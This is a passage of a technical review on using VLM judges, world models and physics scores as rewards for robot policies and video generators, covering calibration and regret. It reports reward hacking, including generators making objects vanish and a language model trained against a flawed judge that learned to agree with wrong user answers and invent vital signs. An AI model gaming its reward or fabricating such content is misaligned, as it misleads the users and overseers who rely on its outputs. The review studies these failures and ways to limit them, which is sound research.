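Sharma and colleagues trained a policy with GPT-4o's verdicts on imagined video, and it became much better at two of four real-robot tasks. They had dropped the KL penalty, which might have been expected to make exploitation easier. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in a conventional simulator that included copies of the test tasks and rewarded true success and partial progress.

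| Task | Starting policy | Trained in the world model | Trained in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 78% | 40% |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 62% | 74% |

The differences on the eggplant tasks far exceed the reported margins of error. Exploitation did not cancel the gain. Several features of the set-up may explain why, but the team did not test them separately.

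The variety of training scenes probably matters most. The policy trained on 17 kinds of tabletop task, none of which was among the four real-robot tests. A trick that exploits one imagined scene gets no reward in the others, whereas a better grasp helps in many of them. The real-robot tests also measured only what carried over to new scenes. When the team instead trained the starting policy on imagined attempts from the test scenes, success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on the other tasks generally fell.

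The starting policy also had a lot of room to improve. It succeeded in only 4% to 8% of the eggplant trials, although in the simulator it often moved in the right direction without finishing. When most attempts clearly fail, even a rather inaccurate judge will usually score real successes well above average, which is enough for weak optimization to make them more common. As a policy improves, the obvious failures disappear, and the judge has to separate successes from failures that resemble them. The policy did not improve on the drawer it could already close most of the time, which would fit this explanation, but one task is weak evidence.

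Short imagined attempts may also have helped, because they left less time for prediction errors to build up. The training algorithm used no KL penalty, but it still clipped each update, which may have helped too.

Using the verdicts to select examples for imitation worked less well than using them as rewards. Sharma and colleagues generated a similar amount of imagined experience with the starting policy, kept the attempts that a VLM judged successful, and trained the policy to imitate them. This gave only 10% and 17% success on the two eggplant tasks. They suggest that imitation may be more vulnerable to hallucinated successes, or that reinforcement learning benefits from letting the policy explore as it improves.

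The results do not rule out some exploitation. The team does not report how the imagined success rate on the four test tasks compared with the real one, or how the remaining attempts failed. More than a quarter of the trials in the blue sink task still failed, and one kind of failure could have become common among them. The team also told GPT-4o that the video might contain artifacts because a model had generated it. That is reasonable advice for a blurry background, but it could also lead GPT-4o to excuse an object that moves without contact. Sharma and colleagues list reward hacking and the exploitation of hallucinated physics as open risks.

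### Restarting and refreshing the world model

Jiang and colleagues reduced accumulated error by starting some imagined attempts shortly before the critical moment. For each task, they chose a restart point based on when the initial policy usually began to have difficulty. The world model received the first frame of a real recording and the last four frames before the restart point, so it didn't have to generate the whole approach before predicting, for example, whether the grasp would hold.

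They updated the world model once during training to account for the changing policy. They first trained it on 1,500 recordings of the starting policy, improved the policy inside it, and then retrained it with 1,000 recordings of the improved policy. The table shows the average true success on two LIBERO suites.

| Version | Recordings used for the world model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 50.0% |
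| Restarts only | 1,500 of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| Restarts only, more data | 2,500 of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| Refresh only | 1,500 of the starting policy, 1,000 of the improved one | 79.7% |
| Restarts and refresh | 1,500 of the starting policy, 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

With the same number of recordings, the refresh added 5.0 percentage points and the restarts added 2.8, so recordings of the improved policy helped more than extra recordings of the old one. But most of the improvement over the starting policy came without the refresh, and the team did not test a version that had neither remedy. They also did not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so chance may account for part of the smaller differences.

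The full method also raised average success on real robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm, across three tasks with 30 trials each. WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a world model without these remedies, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the AgileX. WMPO also uses a different video model, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference.

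Kieto's game provides a cleaner test of how much refreshing the world model helps. The original world model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its own training games, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Retraining it on the policy's games reduced that ratio to 1.16. Kieto then froze both world models and trained the same starting policy in each, with two runs per model. The policies trained in the refreshed model won 58.2% of their real games, and those trained in the original won 49.0%.

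In real-robot experiments, Sharma and colleagues retrained their world model on about 100 recordings for each of the four test tasks. After further training in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer in 95% of trials, up from 62%.

### Discounting doubtful video

Another remedy leaves the world model unchanged and lowers the reward when the video looks unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to give each eight-frame segment a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To create training examples, they generated videos for recorded actions and measured how far these differed from the real recordings in motion, depth, visual features and image quality. Once trained, the network needs only the generated segment, the actions and two earlier frames, so it can also score attempts that never happened. The reward R then becomes

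(1 − α × H) × R

where α sets the strength of the discount.

On 50 human-labeled segments, the network separated hallucinated segments from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, which is worse than chance. In this small sample, the wrong predictions tended to look better than the right ones, so a sharp video does not show that the outcome is correct.

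The effect on the policies was smaller. Average success on three LIBERO suites rose from 48.7% to 63.7% with the hallucination score and to 60.9% without it. The discount raised success by 8.0 percentage points on one suite and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on LIBERO-Goal. A stronger discount, with α at 1 instead of 0.3, raised success there from 61.6% to 66.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team chose α separately for each suite.

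The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit. The version without the score is the team's own rerun of WoVR, without the refresh and with only 200 training steps. It reached 49.6% on the LIBERO-Object suite, while Jiang and colleagues report about 77% without the refresh from an almost identical starting point. The discount may therefore mostly help policies early in training. On a real robot, 32 of 40 trials across two tasks succeeded with the discount and 29 of 40 with WoVR, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

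GRPO can cancel any such discount, because it divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose only one of eight imagined attempts earns a reward, and its success is a hallucination. With a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.5. If the discount lowers the reward to 0.7, the mean and standard deviation shrink in the same proportion, so the advantage is still about 2.5. The discount matters only if the group also contains a more believable success, so it may offer little protection on hard tasks, where real successes are rare.

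### Training the world model on failures

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the world model's optimism with CureWM, a method that fine-tunes the model on altered demonstrations like those in their test, including ones that failed and ones that still succeeded. Each altered sequence begins the same way as a successful one, so the model sees different actions lead to different outcomes from nearly the same situation. A model that ignores the action can't fit such data well.

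All the altered training demonstrations came from LIBERO-Goal. The table compares the repaired model with one given the same amount of extra training on the original data. A value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

| Suite | Failures called successes | Successes called failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
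| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On the first three suites, the model became better at distinguishing successes from failures but remained far from reliable. Three repeats of the training gave weaker results on LIBERO-Goal, where the model still classified 38% to 43% of failures as successes.

LIBERO-10 shows why low optimism alone is a poor goal. The model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it predicted failure for almost everything, including 99.4% of the successes. One likely cause is that the network was trained on a target that shrinks by 1% for every remaining step. LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, and even a certain success 70 steps away has a target slightly below 0.5. A lower threshold would let more successes through, but with an AUROC of 0.493, it would let failures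 through at about the same rate.

A team that measures only optimism could make a model worse without noticing. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labeled all the altered demonstrations as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3%, lower than with the correct labels. But the average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.147.

The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. Training with 140 altered demonstrations that failed produced an average difference of 0.124 between the values of successful and failing actions. Replacing them with 140 ordinary failures of the policy, with the rest of the training unchanged, produced a difference of 0.014. The test also consisted of altered demonstrations, which gave an advantage to training on them.

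For 30 failures on the real robot arm, the repair reduced the number of success-like predictions from 27 to 10. But no policy was trained against the repaired models, so it is unknown whether they are harder to exploit. Using the improved values to choose among candidate actions brought no clear benefit. In one set of kitchen simulations, the repair damaged the policy, which shares a network with the world model. Success at opening a drawer fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Part of the harm came from training the network to reproduce the failed actions.

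A world model's predictions can sometimes be made more physically plausible without recordings of real failures. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered recorded actions without executing them and had its world model generate the results. It then used a VLM trained on human annotations to teach the model to avoid visible defects, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp. The share of videos in which people saw an implausible interaction fell from 48.12% to 6.25%. The model may still generate convincing videos of successful grasps that would fail in reality, because nobody executed the altered actions to check.

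### Updating the world model and the judge together

Guo and colleagues repaired both stages of the pipeline. In each of two rounds, they recorded 50 real attempts at each type of task and fine-tuned the world model on both the successes and the failures. In the replay test described earlier, the fine-tuned model showed 1 of 20 failures as a success, down from 11. It showed 4 of 30 successes as failures, up from 2, but was more accurate overall.

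The earlier calculation suggests that repairing the world model would not have been enough without a better VLM judge. The repair raises the world model's J from 0.38 to 0.82, but if the VLM still passes 8 of 18 failures, the combined J is only 0.19. About 46% of real failures would still earn a reward, down from 58%, and most of the remaining errors would come from the VLM.

The team therefore fine-tuned the VLM on labeled real attempts. Instead of accepting its yes-or-no answer, they counted an attempt as a success only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. A team can raise the threshold to reject more failures, at the risk of also rejecting more real successes.

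A strict threshold suits this method because rejecting a good imagined attempt only wastes some computation, while accepting a bad one trains the policy to imitate a failure. In each round, the team generated 500 imagined attempts per type of task, discarded those that the VLM rejected, and trained the policy to imitate the rest along with the real successes. Average success on five types of real-robot task rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds. Imitating only the successful real attempts raised it to 75.2%.

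The imagined attempts thus added 11.6 percentage points, while real outcomes continued to constrain both the world model and the policy. But the policy was under much less pressure to exploit the judge than in reinforcement learning, because it only imitated accepted attempts and the team collected new real recordings before the second round. The result does not show how reliable the same world model and threshold would be over thousands of updates.

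## Physical-plausibility scores as rewards for video generators

A world model that predicts video is a video generator, and developers now use physical-plausibility scores to steer and train such generators. In reinforcement-learning terms, the generator is the policy and each finished video is a rollout. The judge sees the whole video before rating whether its motion obeys physics. Most of these ratings cover only whether the events look possible, not whether an action achieved its goal.

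### Predictability as a measure of physics

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, built a reward called WMReward from V-JEPA 2, a model that learned to fill in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 predicts features, which are lists of numbers that summarize each part of a video, instead of pixels. This lets it disregard details such as surface texture. The reward takes five steps to compute:

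1. The program takes a window of 16 frames from the generated video.
2. V-JEPA 2 receives the first eight frames and predicts the features of the next eight.
3. V-JEPA 2 then processes all 16 frames, which gives the observed features of the last eight.
4. The program measures the cosine similarity between the predicted and observed features.
5. It moves the window along by eight frames and repeats the comparison. The reward is the average similarity.

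The idea is that a model trained on a lot of ordinary video should predict plausible motion well, so a large prediction error suggests that the video shows something physically odd.

Yuan and colleagues used the reward mainly for best-of-N selection, generating N videos from the same input and keeping the one that scored highest. One test was Physics-IQ, which compares a generated continuation of a real video with what happened next. The generator MAGI-1 scored 55.22 without selection and 60.34 when WMReward was used to select among 16 videos. Selecting instead with the VLM Qwen3-VL 8B, which was asked whether each video showed good physics, gave a score of 54.42. V-JEPA 2's prediction errors evidently carry information about physics that this VLM's answers lacked.

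But predictability also depends on how much happens. A cup on a table is easy to predict if nothing touches it, even if the prompt asked for someone to crush it. WMReward never receives the prompt, so it doesn't penalize a video for leaving out a difficult event. When WMReward chose among eight videos that MAGI-1 generated from text prompts, the share that passed an automatic physics check rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. Human raters noticed less of a loss. When they compared ordinary MAGI-1 videos with ones that WMReward had both steered and selected, they split almost evenly on which followed the prompt better.

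The visual-quality scores are also ambiguous. On the same prompts, selection improved MAGI-1's scores for subject consistency, background consistency and lack of flicker. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better physics caused this, but a video with less movement would also score higher on all three. The benchmark they used, VBench, also measures the amount of motion, which would help separate the two explanations, but the six measures they report don't include it.

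### Subtracting the error on frozen frames

*SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where WMReward chose the less eventful video. One prompt described a statue on a rotating base, with its shadow moving across the wall. WMReward chose a video in which the statue hardly moved, although another candidate showed it rotating smoothly.

SPAR corrects for this by measuring how predictable the same scene would be if nothing happened. It repeats the video's first frame 16 times to make one frozen clip, and does the same with the middle frame. If E is the prediction error, or 1 minus the cosine similarity, the basic reward is

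average E on the frozen clips − average E on the video itself

Suppose one video shows an untouched cup and has an error of 0.10, while its frozen clips have an error of 0.09. Another shows a weight crushing the cup and has an error of 0.20, while its frozen clips have an error of 0.24. WMReward ranks the untouched cup first because its error is lower. SPAR subtracts each video's error from that of its frozen clips, so the untouched cup gets −0.01 and the crushed cup ranks first with +0.04. The subtraction cancels any difficulty that comes from the look of the scene, provided that the look adds the same amount to both errors.

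The full method also gives more weight to the parts of the picture with the largest errors, gives less weight to the moments with the largest errors, and includes a small term for how much a longer history helps the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues generated three videos per prompt with MiniMax-H3 and had each method choose one. The random row shows the expected score of a video picked at random, and the last row uses only the part of the SPAR score that comes from the frozen clips.

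| Method of choosing | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.59 | 62.08 | 59.81 |
| WMReward | 42.88 | 61.88 | 61.11 |
| SPAR, basic formula | 43.49 | 64.17 | 60.56 |
| SPAR, full method | 44.47 | 65.00 | 62.78 |
| SPAR, frozen clips only | 40.75 | 63.75 | 62.78 |

WMReward did no better than chance on PhyGenBench, which covers phenomena such as light, heat and forces, but it beat chance on the other two benchmarks. In a study of 15 scenes, people rated the plausibility of its picks at 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for SPAR's picks and 3.66 for a random candidate.

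SPAR has a modest advantage on PhyGenBench. With a different generator, Wan2.2, and the same settings, SPAR scored 64.38, compared with 62.78 for a random pick and 61.25 for WMReward. When GPT-6 Sol took over most of the grading of the MiniMax-H3 videos, SPAR's lead over a random pick shrank from 2.9 points to 0.9.

The last row of the table suggests a new weakness. The frozen clips contain no motion, yet choosing by them alone matched the full method on VideoPhy-2 Hard and beat chance on PhyGenBench. Part of SPAR's gain there may therefore come from the appearance of two frames. A generator trained on this reward might raise it by producing frames that are hard for V-JEPA 2 to predict when frozen, regardless of what happens between them.

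Choosing the best of three videos would hardly reveal that a score can be exploited. If 1% of a generator's videos exploit the score, this selection can raise their share to at most about 3%, because at least one of the three candidates must already contain the exploit. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because its effect compounds over many updates. Zhang and colleagues used SPAR only for selection, so their results do not show how it would hold up as a training reward.

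### Vanishing objects and static videos

Training on a physics score did produce a clear exploit in work by Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?* Their method, NewtonRewards, trains a generator on simulated videos of objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on ramps. In all of these, acceleration is constant. A separate network estimates the optical flow φ, which is how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The main penalty is the squared size of

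φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)

The penalty is zero when acceleration is constant, because the flow then changes by the same amount at every step, but it is also zero when nothing moves. When trained on this penalty alone, the generator reduced motion toward zero by making objects disappear.

The full method adds a second penalty, based on how much the V-JEPA 2 features of the generated video differ from those of a simulated reference. A missing object changes the features, so the method now penalizes the generator when an object disappears. The table shows how much each version improved on the generator as it was before this training.

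| Measure | Motion penalty alone | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Error in acceleration | 23.75% lower | 8.46% lower |
| Error in velocity | 1.97% lower | 5.87% lower |
| Error in position | 3.92% lower | 12.39% lower |

Someone who checked only acceleration, the quantity closest to the penalty, would have chosen the version that made objects vanish. That version still reduced the average position error, so the objects probably remained in many of the videos.

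Le and colleagues optimized the penalty more strongly than best-of-N selection does. They could calculate how each small change to the generator would affect the penalty, so they could adjust the generator to lower it directly instead of relying on chance to produce a low-penalty sample.

A video can also keep its objects but show very little movement. In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe this static collapse as a general tendency of text-to-video generators. They do not attribute it to physics rewards, but a reward for avoiding violations would not discourage it.

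Their own generator, LingBot-Video, therefore trains on a separate reward for movement. A VLM rates the amount of motion in each video from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The team chose a VLM over optical flow so that the score would reflect meaningful movement by the subject. Another reward penalizes motion that looks slower than in reality. Slow motion is a milder form of the same problem because it reduces the change between frames without stopping the action.

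LingBot-Video uses six rewards, including one for physical plausibility and one for movement. The training program standardizes each reward within a group of videos generated from the same prompt, then adds the standardized scores with fixed weights. The generator could exploit the movement reward by adding needless motion, so the other five rewards need to penalize such motion.

### Very high scores among good videos

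Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, place the cause of reward hacking in the way developers train the judge. Their judge is a VLM that learned from human pass-or-fail labels, including labels for whether motion obeys physics and whether bodies and objects keep a sensible shape. The usual training method shows the judge a passing video i and a failing video j and minimizes

−log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

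Here r is the judge's score and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the passing video's score rises above the failing one's, but it does not limit how much scores can vary among passing videos. A judge may therefore give a few of them extremely high scores because of some superficial feature, which the generator then learns to reproduce.

Suppose that in a group of eight videos, four fail and score 0, and four pass and score 3. GRPO then gives each passing video an advantage of 1. If the judge raises one passing video's score to 6, that video's advantage becomes about 2.0 and the other three fall to about 0.5. The update then reinforces that video's peculiarities more than the features all four passing videos share.

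The remedy is to add pairs of passing videos and train the judge to treat them as ties. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, which flattens the peaks in the judge's scores. Lian and colleagues do not add ties between failing videos, because one failure can be much worse than another. They trained the judge on 350,000 pairs with one passing and one failing video, plus 150,000 ties, then used it to train the generator HunyuanVideo.

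| Version | Judge's accuracy | Generator's human fidelity | Generator's motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Judge without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Judge with ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two judges were almost equally accurate, yet the one with ties produced a clearly better generator.

However, the evidence that ties prevent hacking is indirect. The judge without ties also improved the generator on both measures, so neither run shows a reward rising while quality falls. The human-fidelity measure covers anatomy, clothes and identity, so it is a poor test of whether objects fall or collide correctly. Ties also address only the spread of scores among videos that people had passed. They do not directly prevent the judge from mistaking a failed video for a good one.

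### Rules and learned scores

A rule-based reward that compares the generated video with a real recording closes some of these gaps. In *PhysRVG*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) give their generator the first five frames of a real video showing a collision, a pendulum, a fall or a rolling object, and have it continue the scene. A person marks the object in the first frame, and a tracking model follows it through both the real and the generated video. The reward is the negative of the average distance between the object's center positions in the two videos. A generated object that stays still earns little, because the real object moves.

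When the team trained on the plain distance, the generator still took a shortcut, favoring simple straight-line motion and avoiding collisions. This is probably because a collision takes up only a few frames, while the distance is averaged over all of them. The team then made errors count three times as much at the moment of impact and twice as much in the neighboring frames.

According to the team, example videos show that this fixed the collisions. The averages hardly changed, with the distance from the true path falling from 15.41 to 15.03 and the overlap between the real and generated objects staying at 0.64. Anyone looking only at those averages would have missed both the exploit and its repair. The reward as a whole was effective, since ordinary fine-tuning without reinforcement learning had left the distance at 46.27.

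PhysRVG's reward can still miss other errors because it follows only the centers of the marked objects. A ball could change shape, spin the wrong way or lose its color without much penalty, and the reward doesn't check unmarked objects. It also relies on a learned tracker, and a generator might learn to produce images that the tracker follows incorrectly. NewtonRewards depends on its optical-flow network in a similar way.

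Rule-based rewards also apply to a narrow range of situations. PhysRVG needs a recording of the real event, so it cannot score videos for a new prompt that lacks one, and it penalizes outcomes that differ from the recording but are equally plausible. The constant-acceleration rule does not apply when a ball bounces. WMReward, SPAR and SoliReward can all score videos of tearing paper or pouring water without a reference video, but it is harder to foresee how a generator could exploit them than it is with NewtonRewards, whose formula clearly gives an empty scene a perfect score.

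### Doing nothing breaks no laws

A robot can avoid every physical violation by not moving, since a motionless arm cannot pass through objects, drop them or accelerate abruptly. If a judge of robot actions scores only how plausible a rollout looks, the robot can safely earn a high reward by staying still and would risk losing it by trying a difficult grasp. SoliReward's tie method would not help, because it trains the judge to score a still video that passes the physics check as highly as an eventful one.

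Rewarding movement only partly solves the problem, because an arm can move without touching the object. LingBot-Video's physics reward also checks that the requested action took place, involved the right object, and left that object in the right state. Part of the score therefore depends on judging whether the task succeeded, which brings back the false positives of ordinary success judges.

The way a program combines the scores also affects what the policy learns. Suppose a motionless arm gets 1 for plausibility and 0 for success, while an attempt gets 0.6 for plausibility and succeeds 30% of the time. Adding the scores gives 1.0 for staying still and an average of 0.9 for trying, so the policy learns to stay still. Multiplying them, as SayCan did with its two scores, gives 0 for staying still and an average of about 0.18 for trying.

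## How well calibrated a judge must be before training against it

Before training, a team can test a judge on attempts with known outcomes. The usual measurements assess different things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on the rest. The arithmetic is the same for prospective verdicts (given before an attempt) and retrospective ones (given after it), but nearly all the experiments concern retrospective verdicts.

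### Calibration, discrimination and false positives

Calibration is how closely a judge's probabilities match observed success rates. If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the attempts it scores 0.8 succeed. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well the scores separate successes from failures. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that pass, and it depends on the score required to pass.

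Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts, 90 of them succeed, and any score above 0.5 is a pass. Here is how four imaginary judges would do:

| Judge's scores | Calibrated? | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every attempt | Yes | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.98 for successes, 0.90 for failures | No | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.10 for every attempt | No | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1.00 for 75 successes, 0.60 for the other 15 successes and all 10 failures | Yes | 0.92 | 100% |

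The first judge is calibrated but cannot distinguish between attempts. The second ranks the attempts perfectly, and a pass mark of 0.95 would remove all its errors. The third rewards no attempts, including failures, much like the world model that rejected nearly every success on LIBERO-10. The fourth does well on two of the three measures but still passes every failure, because an attempt it scores 0.60 is more likely than not to be a success.

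### The same judge at two success rates

A judge's precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that are right, depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If a policy succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so its precision is only 32%. If half of the attempts succeed, it passes 450 successes and 50 failures, and its precision is 90%. To reach 90% precision on the weaker policy while still passing 90% of successes, the judge could pass only about one failure in 190.

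Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain many successes. Navasardyan and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of successes and failures in FailBench, and 54% of its attempts are failures. A judge that correctly labeled 77% of successes and 77% of failures, in line with the best mean score on FailBench, would have a precision of 74% on that mix. On a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, its precision would be 15%.

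Low precision harms training more when the judge repeats the same errors. If the judge in the first example errs at random, a success earns an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.1, so by the constant-error result, enough training takes the success rate toward 100%. If the judge instead always passes the same kinds of failure, which make up 10% of all failures, those failures earn the same reward as the successes that pass. The reweighting formula then multiplies both by the same factor, so the success rate cannot rise above 32%, the judge's precision on the starting policy, however strong the optimization.

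A real policy may end above or below that ceiling, depending on whether the successes or the rewarded failures are easier to learn. But the calculation helps with a disagreement that Gupta and Joshi list as open in their survey of noisy verifiers (programs and models that check language models' answers). Some researchers advise choosing a verifier for its precision, others for its Youden's index J. J is the better guide when errors are random, and precision is better when they repeat.

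Low precision also affects individual updates. In GRPO with groups of eight and a 5% success rate, this judge passes at least one attempt in about 70% of groups. In 56% of those groups, every attempt it passes is a failure. Random errors cancel out over many groups, but errors that repeat push the policy in the same direction each time.

### Why a good test result expires

If training followed the reweighting formula exactly, a judge calibrated on the starting policy would stay calibrated. The formula changes a rollout's frequency based only on its score, so the share of successes among rollouts with the same score would stay the same. The average score would therefore equal the true success rate throughout training, and the policy could raise its average score only by succeeding more often.

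This argument requires the judge to be calibrated at every score, including scores that the starting policy rarely gets but that strong optimization makes common. If one rollout in 200 scores above 0.95, a test on 500 rollouts contains two or three of them, far too few to check the judge's calibration in that range.

Real training also departs from the formula because neural networks learn some behaviors faster than others and produce new ones. If a team calibrates the judge on another robot's recordings, the test set may not match even the starting policy. For example, an attempt that the judge described above passes has a 90% chance of being a real success on a balanced test set, but a 32% chance if it comes from a policy that succeeds 5% of the time.

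CriticHack hints at such drift. Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.539 on the main starting policy for the drawer task. It was 0.372 in the second drawer study, whose starting policy had already been trained against Robometer and RoboReward, although the AUROC for separating successes from all failures was still 0.813. The two studies used different drawer layouts, so earlier training may not explain the whole difference.

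The evidence from language models is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In a medical task, a weak judge credited more and more criteria as training went on, and the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another study, flawed unit tests passed no more wrong programs after 800 training steps than before. A judge's errors do not always grow during training, but testing it beforehand cannot show whether they will.

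### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to set a pass mark with a guaranteed error rate. To limit false positives to 5%, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 failed rollouts that the judge has never trained on.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Pass a new rollout only if it scores above the 95th of the 99.

If the new rollout is also a failure and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five is therefore at most 5%, however bad the judge is, though a bad judge rejects more successes at that pass mark.

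Robot failure detectors usually apply the method to successes, because that requires no recorded failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its alarm threshold from normal runs only, which limits how often normal runs trigger an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) similarly limits the chance of flagging a successful rollout as a failure. It calls this chance the false-positive rate, but for a reward it is the false-negative rate. Neither guarantee limits how many failures are judged successes, which matters more in training. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes setting the threshold on held-out successes, then measuring false positives separately on failures and near misses.

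All these guarantees assume that the calibration rollouts and future rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The paper on two-armed robots notes that worn hardware, sensor drift or a change of operator can break this assumption. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies such shifts with a fixed policy. Even then, according to Navasardyan and colleagues, detectors that read a policy's internal signals lose accuracy when the scene has clutter, new lighting or unfamiliar objects.

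Training against the threshold breaks the assumption because it rewards the failures that pass. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's failures pass, and the judge always passes the same kinds. If a pass earns 1 and a rejection 0, then under the reweighting formula the share of failures that pass rises to 28% when 1/β is 2, and to 74% when 1/β is 4. Guo and colleagues' pass mark of 0.8, which had no conformal guarantee, would be vulnerable to the same effect in longer training.

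*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the guarantee fails when someone uses it to choose a policy. Choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate. The paper's remedy is to cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of any action to a trusted old policy's. If the cap is 3 and applies to whole rollouts, a failure that fools the judge in 1% of the old policy's rollouts can occur in at most 3% of the new policy's.

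Their method uses labeled data from the old policy to set the cap. It starts with a very cautious cap and loosens it until the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, reaches the user's limit. Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, where it kept the risk near or below the chosen limits. They did not test it on robots, and the method requires the probability that each policy gives to an action, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion policy like CriticHack's.

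*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that standard conformal guarantees do not carry over directly to repeated policy updates, because each new policy depends on earlier data and also determines what data come next.

### Low error can still mean high regret

Regret is how far a trained policy falls short of the best policy that the same training could have produced with the true reward. The main finding of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is that a low training error in the learned reward function does not guarantee low regret, because the error is averaged over one dataset and training a policy against the learned reward can take the policy outside that data.

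*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose good outputs have a true value of 0 and bad ones −1. The judge scores the good ones correctly but gives the bad ones +0.5. If 1% of the starting policy's outputs are bad, the judge's average squared error is only 0.0225. But once 1/β exceeds about 9.2, more than half of the trained policy's outputs are bad.

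They also prove when a low error is enough. With a KL penalty, and assuming that training reaches the best policy under it,

regret ≤ C × V / (2β)

V is the variance of the judge's error on the labeled data. C, the coverage factor, is the largest factor by which training on the judge's reward, the true reward, or any mixture of the two could make any output more common than it is in those data. Regret is therefore low if the labeled data contain many examples of whatever the policy might learn to do, the judge's error on those data is nearly constant, and the optimization is not too strong. A constant error is harmless because it shifts every score equally.

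In the example, labels from the starting policy give a V of about 0.022. The share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 50%, so C is 50. With 1/β at 9.2, the bound is about 5, which is useless because true values range only from −1 to 0. If half of the labeled outputs were bad, C would be at most 2 and the judge's error would be obvious.

No training method can remove the dependence on coverage in every case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for any learning method, there is a true reward for which regret is at least of order √(Cε), where ε is the average squared error of the best available reward model and C is again a measure of coverage. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.0001 and C is 100, regret can still be about 0.1.

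Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the effect of label coverage on a language model that answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user only 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. After the team corrected the judge using 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the optimized model still got more than 33% wrong, because nearly all the labels had gone to correct answers. The error rate fell to 2.1% when they then drew 256 labels from a distribution that favors answers the judge might cause the model to give.

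In a second experiment, the model wrote medical notes, and the judge's scoring rules rewarded notes that recorded vital signs. The team revised the rules after labeling eight notes. When those notes came from the starting model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the other distribution, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model, rather than physicians, supplied the reference labels.

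Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for simplified policies, wrong scores on initially rare outputs barely affect training within a limited time. For this to hold over longer training, those outputs must start out exponentially rarer. A rare error is therefore much less worrying in a short run than in a long one. This makes the finding compatible with the previous result, although the two seem to reach opposite conclusions about rare outputs.

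Shang and colleagues also show that an error usually does little harm if the wrong score is below the starting policy's average, because training moves away from such outputs. Scores above the average need more care, even accurate ones. In their experiments, giving partial credit to partly correct answers could hold training back if the starting model produced those answers much more often than fully correct ones. A judge that gives 4 out of 5 to a nearly inserted peg might teach a robot to stop before the peg is fully in.

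### No safe false-positive rate

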